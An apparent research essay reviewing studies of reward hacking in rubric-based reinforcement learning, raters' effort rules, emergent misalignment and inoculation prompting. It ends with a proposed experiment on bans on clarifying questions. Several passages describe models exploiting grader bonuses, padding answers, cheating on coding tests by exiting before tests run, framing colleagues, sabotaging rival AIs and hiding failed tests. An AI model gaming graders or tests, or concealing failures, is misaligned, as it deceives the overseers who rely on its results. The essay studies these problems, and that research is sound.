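Researchers can test whether a model learns a grader's preference by deliberately adding one. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added 0.5 to an answer's score whenever it had a chosen feature. The four features were specific words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. For each feature, they trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health.

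The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. The researchers suspect that in the other two, the feature was too rare in that kind of answer for the model to find it in time. This fits the earlier point that reinforcement learning can't reward a clarifying question until the model has written one.

The model exploited a feature sooner if it was associated with good answers early in training. In the instruction-following data, the odds of finding the chosen words were 1.09 times as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the model was exploiting the bonus by step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 and exploitation began at step 478. If this pattern holds more widely, models should quickly learn to exploit a rule that favors length or detail, because good answers often have both. Six cases are too few to establish the pattern, and a bonus of 0.5 is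 much cruder than the slight preferences found in most human data.

The bonus for self-praise also made the model worse at its task. On HealthBench, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the bonus.

### Answers that cover too much

Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted items, nine that each require a different fact and one that requires brevity. A short answer with the five facts the user needs scores 6 out of 10, while an answer that includes all nine facts but is far too long scores 9.

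These proportions are realistic. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) sorted 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. In HealthBench's rubrics, which physicians wrote, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. The paper points out that a writer can list what an answer should contain but not every way it might be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

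They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, using rubrics of this kind and a strong grader. Three leading models then compared its answers with its answers from before training. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows how their ratings changed without the rubric, on a seven-point scale.

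| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |

The trained model's answers were much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation and that they did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics. The judges were language models, although they agreed with human experts on individual rubric items about as well as experts agree with one another.

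A weak grader made the problem worse, as a hurried rater might. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited items that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. The grader most often erred by accepting answers that met only half of a two-part requirement or that covered the right topic without making the required claim.

Models can easily earn rubric points by adding disclaimers. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an item that requires the response to recommend consulting a healthcare provider before taking any action. A model can satisfy this item by adding the same sentence to every answer, even when the question involves no danger. A user might attribute that sentence to a cautious human rater, but it could come from a single line in a rubric.

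A clarifying question would probably score badly under most such rubrics, even if no rule forbids asking. If the items come from a complete reference answer, as they did for Gunjal and colleagues, a reply that only asks for a missing detail meets hardly any of them. Rubric writers could add an item that rewards asking, but they would need vague prompts to go with it, and He and colleagues deliberately avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions.

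*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) suggests that machine graders mostly reward coverage rather than length itself. All six graders gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question, because those answers met more of the criteria. But a model whose answers averaged about 520 characters scored about the same overall as one whose answers averaged about 230 (means of 0.875 and 0.868).

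*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from training. Training a model with a reward that added up points for individual rubric items lowered a separate score for how appropriate its medical answers were, from 54.1 to about 25. Making the answers 42% shorter didn't restore the score, but supervised fine-tuning on answers released with the same rubrics raised it to 66.3. The harm came from using the rubrics as an additive reward.

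Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), answers averaged 683 tokens before training, 425 after training with human-written rubrics, and 364 after training with the paper's own method. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that separate criteria leave a policy fewer loopholes than a single overall score. Developers can also make a rubric harder to game. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, ignores a random selection of items at each training step so the policy can't rely on a fixed template.

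### Effort rules for rubric writers

People who write rubrics can shirk too, by listing only a few obvious points. Companies and researchers have responded by setting rules about the number of items and reviewing rubrics closely.

For the *ProfBench* (2025) test, people with doctorates, business degrees or similar experience spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, and reviewers marked 41.4% of their criteria as needing improvement. For *Xpertbench* (2026), another test, reviewers returned weak criteria until the writers fixed them, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of tasks. *RubricBench* (2026) compares machine-written rubrics with human ones and tells its human writers to list essential conditions rather than an exhaustive checklist.

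Rules like these also apply to language models that write rubrics. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) and *EvoRubric* (2026) both use reinforcement learning to train such models and adjust the reward according to the number of rubric items.

| Rubrics | Writer | Rule on the number of items |
|---|---|---|
| *ProfBench* | Experts | About 15 to 60 |
| *RubricBench* | Human annotators | 2 to 10 |
| He and colleagues | Experts | No more than 20 |
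| Gunjal and colleagues | Language model | 7 to 20 |
| *RUBRIC-ARROW* | Language model | Bonus for the shortest list that matches human preferences, if such lists average at least 5 items |
| *EvoRubric* | Language model | Penalty above 10 |

Upper limits are as common as minimums here, so these rules don't all push toward longer lists. The bonus in *RUBRIC-ARROW* is a pure effort rule. It rewards brevity, but the minimum of five items keeps the model from earning the bonus by skimping.

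A high minimum could still lengthen an assistant's answers. Suppose an expert believes that eight points determine whether an answer is good but has to list 15. The expert adds seven minor points, and if every item counts equally, an answer that covers only the eight important ones earns 53% of the reward. With the weights from Gunjal and colleagues, 1.0 for an essential item and 0.3 for an optional one, the same answer earns 79%, so the incentive to pad is smaller but still there.

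*PRBench* (2025), a test of financial and legal reasoning, tells experts to limit each criterion to one aspect of the answer. This makes grading more reliable, but it can also split one important requirement into several items that each earn points. Experts can offset this by giving negative weights, down to −10, to criteria that describe harmful or irrelevant statements.

In this version of the original hypothesis, a rule for human workers changes the rubric, which then changes the model. The effect can also pass through another model. He et al. trained a language model on thousands of expert rubrics and used it to write the rubrics for training their assistant, so any habit of the experts could carry over to prompts the experts never saw.

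No published study appears to have varied the minimum number of items and then measured the length of a trained model's answers. The indirect evidence is mixed. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, answers that met more of the items requiring content tended to be longer, but the human-written rubrics in *Health-SCORE* made answers shorter. The highest minimum in the table comes from a test, which could affect an assistant only if a developer trained on similar rubrics or used the test scores to choose between versions of a model.

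## Whether the learned habit is a general disposition

A model trained on full answers to vague requests will probably guess the missing details when someone writes "Plan a trip for my family". It may do so only because the request resembles its training prompts, in which case guessing is a narrow habit. Or it may have acquired a general disposition to guess, which would also show in situations unlike the training data. A chatbot that guesses the wrong country wastes a minute of the user's time, but an agent with this disposition might delete one of two similarly named customer databases without checking that it was the right one.

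If guessing is a disposition, the model should also guess on kinds of tasks that no rater worked on, and keep guessing after a user writes "ask me if anything is unclear". It might also treat any pause as a failure, and so stop reporting problems or admitting that it couldn't finish. Shaikh and colleagues got a mixed result when they told GPT-3.5 Turbo to ask questions. It asked many follow-up questions but still very few clarifying ones.

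OpenAI has run broader tests of this kind on traits it trained on purpose. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of data on traits such as honesty and openness to correction into ordinary reinforcement learning. The resulting model scored better on 44 of 53 evaluations than a model trained with the same computing power but without this data. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health. When the models were prompted to play a harmful character, the trait-trained model's health answers worsened less than the comparison model's.

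Models can therefore learn a general disposition from training in one domain. But the researchers picked broad traits and wrote scenarios that tested those traits under pressure, whereas a minimum length or a ban on questions affects only one feature of an answer.

### Habits that depend on how a prompt looks

Developers assemble training data from many separate sets, and a model can learn to associate a behavior with incidental surface features of one set. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, traced such habits in Tülu 3, a model whose developers released all its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, and 85% of those uses are in one set of coding problems. Tülu 3 sometimes answers formally worded questions with unrequested code.

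Tülu 3 also has a habit of giving short answers to prompts with a certain layout. Some of its training tasks ask it to extract information from a text, using labels such as "Context:" and requesting a yes or no. Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions into this layout without asking for short replies. Tülu 3 used 70% fewer tokens on average, often giving one word and no reasoning, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, a model from a different company, barely changed. Tülu 3 had extended the short-answer convention to tasks where it reduced accuracy, but only when the prompt looked like those training tasks.

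The researchers also showed that particular training examples caused one of Tülu 3's habits. About 250 examples correct false premises in questions about inventions, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. From these, the model learned to deny true premises in similar questions, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When the researchers retrained it with fewer of these examples, or added questions with true premises, it made this mistake less often and still rejected more than 90% of the false premises.

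If only one of a developer's vendors bans clarifying questions, and that vendor's prompts have a recognizable style, the model might guess on prompts in that style and ask questions on others. An average rate of questions would hide this difference, so a test should include the same requests in several wordings and layouts. Reinforcement learning may not remove the habit, since Murray and colleagues found early evidence that this training can weaken or strengthen what a model learned in fine-tuning.

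### When a narrow lesson spreads

Some narrow training has wide effects. A model fine-tuned to write code with undisclosed security flaws may also start promoting anti-human views in unrelated conversations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it even with harmless examples in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that training shifts the model away from its usual helpful character because the examples look like the work of an assistant with bad intentions.

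Anthropic has a similar worry about rules. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that training a model on quite narrow behavior often changes its broader understanding of what it is. For example, if Claude learned to follow a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this didn't serve the user, it might generalize that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to.

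This example is the nearest published statement of what an effort rule might do, though the document cites no experiment for it. By the same reasoning, a vendor that rejects every incomplete answer could teach a model that its work must never look unfinished. Such a model would be less likely to ask clarifying questions, and as a coding agent it could be more likely to hide a failed test.

### Stating the rule during training

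Developers can limit how far a behavior spreads by asking for it in the training prompts and leaving the request out afterward, a method called inoculation prompting. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters, and it learned to use both Spanish and capitals everywhere. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the finished model answered ordinary requests in English, though still often in capitals. They think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior.

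The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Models trained on flawed code with a prompt that described the models as malicious still wrote flawed code, but were much less hostile elsewhere. Telling the model that its code often contains a subtle error also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention the error did not.

The closest parallel to an effort rule comes from *Inoculation Prompting*, in which Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on conversations where a user proposed a solution to a mathematics problem and the assistant agreed. The user was always right in this data, but the model learned to agree with wrong solutions too. Most of the added instructions that presented the user's solution as correct reduced this sycophancy. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

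A developer whose raters weren't allowed to ask questions could try the same thing by adding "Answer without asking questions" to those training prompts. The instruction would then account for the direct answers, and the model might still ask questions without it. The developer would need no new labels but would have to know about the ban, which is a problem if the vendor keeps its rules private. Adding the instruction where no ban existed would probably do little harm. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they inoculated against behavior absent from the data, although one model became worse at following instructions.

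Both papers studied only supervised fine-tuning. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the method in reinforcement learning. They gave Llama 3.3 70B coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Models that learned to cheat also became more willing to do things like frame a colleague. Models given a system prompt that described cheating as acceptable in this case still cheated, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. The result may not hold for every model, since Jose and Stastny mention another team that found no measurable benefit.

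Reasons can also appear in the training answers themselves. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied scenarios that tempt a model to reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging a rival AI's work. Training on about 10,000 examples of resisting temptation in similar scenarios reduced misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. Training on answers that more often discussed the ethics of the choice reduced it to about 3%. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice.

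These results suggest that a rule alone may not generalize far, since thousands of demonstrations without reasons had little effect even on similar cases. They also suggest that raters who state their assumptions could help by explaining why they made them. But raters can't sensibly tell a user that they are guessing because their manager forbids questions, so that reason would have to go in the training prompt.

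### Learning about rules by reading

A model could also learn raters' rules without training on their work, because labeling guidelines, leaks and news reports about the rules are on the web. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) showed that training a model on text about AI can affect its behavior. They trained small models from scratch on varying amounts of such text. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%, and adding documents about misaligned AI increased it. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

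OpenAI examined the same idea in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* According to Jose and Stastny, OpenAI found that the effects often did not persist after further training.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well a model keeps following rules it has read about. The model, which chooses ships for trading runs in a fictional setting, first read 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter with seven clauses. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favored profit reduced that rate to 13%.

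A dataset of clear requests with direct answers is ambiguous in the same way. It fits both "always answer at once" and "ask if something is missing", so other training text about assistants could determine which rule a model learns. The 2% result suggests that a few examples of vague requests answered with questions could influence this more than a large amount of such text.

Rules had less effect when the model only read about them. In another experiment, the fine-tuning examples covered five of the charter's clauses. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two clauses without showing anyone following them. A model that had only read about Google's ban on skipping would therefore be unlikely to adopt it firmly.

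Publishing the reason for a rule may not help much either. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating on tests as useful to developers, who could then fix the weaknesses it exposed. The model spoke well of cheating even when challenged. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Training on other documents did link cheating to a new trait, a preference for judging actions by their consequences. Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can create associations more reliably than it can break them.

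A model could therefore explain that raters' employers banned questions only to prevent laziness, and still guess instead of asking. Developers also can't find out whether it has a disposition by asking about its views. The two versions of Baines and colleagues' dispatcher endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, although one usually ignored it.

### Habits that come from deployment

In March 2026, users complained that several GPT-5-series models ended their answers with engagement bait, teasing lines meant to keep a conversation going. Some blamed reinforcement learning. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon*, a researcher's personal post, describes a test of that explanation in which the researcher ran the models without a system prompt, the instructions a company adds to every conversation in its own app.

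The question "How can I rake my yard?" is known to produce bait, but none of 450 answers to it contained any, so the true rate for that question is very likely below 0.7%. Eight models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also produced no bait in 864 answers to varied questions. On ChatGPT's website, the bait seemed to have started in several models at once. The researcher still saw it on March 16 but couldn't reproduce it the next day. A change to the system prompt could easily cause such a pattern, whereas retraining several models would normally take much longer.

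A habit that persists without a system prompt can't be caused by the deployment instructions. If it disappears, the instructions were necessary, but training may still have made the model unusually prone to the habit when given such instructions, as the post acknowledges. A researcher could check this by giving the same system prompt to models with different training. If only some of them produced bait, training must have contributed.

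The test also found that, without any system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini offered to do extra work in 71% of its answers and GPT-5.4 nano in 57%, compared with 6% for Gemini 3 Flash. This habit can't have come from deployment. A rule that raters must do more than the minimum could produce it, but so could a company's wish for a proactive assistant. The wordiness that Borisov and colleagues measured also appeared without the companies' hidden instructions, so it probably came from training too.

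Training includes more than raters' work, however. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes character training, in which developers deliberately shape a model's personality and manner, partly by removing stock phrases such as "Certainly" from the data. Character training could erase a habit that came from raters or create one that looks as if it did. Outsiders can rarely tell where a habit came from, because little public research on character training existed as of mid-2026.

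### How later models inherit habits

An effort rule might affect models long after a vendor has dropped it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that today's model behavior will carry over to later models by default, partly because companies train new models on text from older ones. It cites an experiment in which researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat, then kept only the reasoning from attempts where it didn't cheat. A second model trained on this reasoning still became more inclined to cheat. Similarly, a developer who removed every answer based on a bad guess might still pass on the tendency to guess, because the remaining answers would come from a model that rarely considered asking.

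Users and software developers can also make a model's habit persist. A business may build software that sends a model a brief order and expects a finished document. If the next model replied with a question, the software would fail and the business would complain, even though the change had only removed a fault. OpenAI had trouble retiring GPT-4o partly because users were attached to its mannerisms. Staff at an AI company may also hesitate to change behavior they have already observed in billions of conversations.

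Forethought gives an argument but no measurements, and it expects some habits to be easy to change. Developers can train against a narrow habit once they notice it, but may struggle to change a more abstract attitude quickly. If that is right, long answers should be easier to correct than a general reluctance to stop and check. Users' expectations also preserve only behavior that people already rely on, so they would do little to keep a habit in place in a new kind of product.

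### An experiment that would isolate the rule

To find out what an effort rule does, a developer would have to change only that rule. Suppose the developer has 2,000 prompts, half of which lack a fact needed to answer them. It randomly assigns raters to three groups with the same pay, time limit and prompts, then fine-tunes copies of one starting model on each group's answers. It trains a fourth set of copies on the second group's answers, with the ban stated in the prompts.

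| Model | Guidelines for its raters | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Nothing about questions | Unchanged |
| Ban | No questions in place of an answer | Unchanged |
| Checks | Questions allowed, with frequent inspection | Unchanged |
| Stated ban | Same answers as for the ban | "Answer without asking questions" added |

The inspected group is needed because a ban could make raters work harder as well as stop them from asking questions. If the ban and the inspections lead to equally careful answers, but only the model trained under the ban guesses, the missing questions probably caused the guessing. Raters would have to redo rejected answers so that every group covered the same prompts. At $5 per demonstration, the 6,000 answers would cost $30,000, far less than the preference-data contract that Lambert calls small.

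Before training, the developer should count the questions in each group's answers. If raters without a rule rarely ask questions, a ban would remove almost nothing and the experiment can't test the hypothesis.

Every model should then take the same tests without a system prompt. The table shows how the model trained under the ban should differ from the one trained without a rule.

| Test | If the ban taught a habit | If it taught a disposition |
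|---|---|---|
| Vague requests like those in training | Guesses more | Guesses more |
| Similar requests in a new style | Little or no difference | Guesses more |
| Agent tasks, such as choosing between two databases | No difference | Acts without checking more often |
| Vague requests with an instruction to ask if unclear | Asks as often | Asks less |
| Tasks that can't be completed | Reports failure as often | May hide failure more often |

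Training results vary by chance, so the developer would need to repeat the training several times for each model. A permutation test measures how often randomly reassigning the model labels among the runs would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per model, even if every run of one model scores higher than every run of the other, the two-sided p-value is 0.1, which is weak evidence. With five runs per model, the same result gives a p-value of 0.008.

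Kern and colleagues used much of this design in their study of hateful tweets. They collected three labels per tweet under each task layout and repeated the classifier training ten times for each layout. An experiment on effort rules would vary the guidelines instead of the layout, and would train assistants that write answers instead of classifiers.

The developer could run a second version with raters who compare answers, to see whether the ban affects the reward model. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes a suitable check that uses pairs of answers differing mainly in one feature. On average, the features it studied correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of trained models but −0.12 with those of people. Here, one answer could be an itinerary and the other the same itinerary preceded by a question about the budget. If the reward model trained under the ban penalized the question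 more than the reward model trained without a rule did, the ban would have changed the reward.

Finally, the developer could test how hard the damage is to repair by replacing 2% of the answers written under the ban, or 40 demonstrations, with good clarifying questions and training the model again. If the retrained model asked questions as often as the model trained without a rule did on every test, including the agent tasks, developers could correct the effect with few new demonstrations and without knowing which vendor had imposed the ban.
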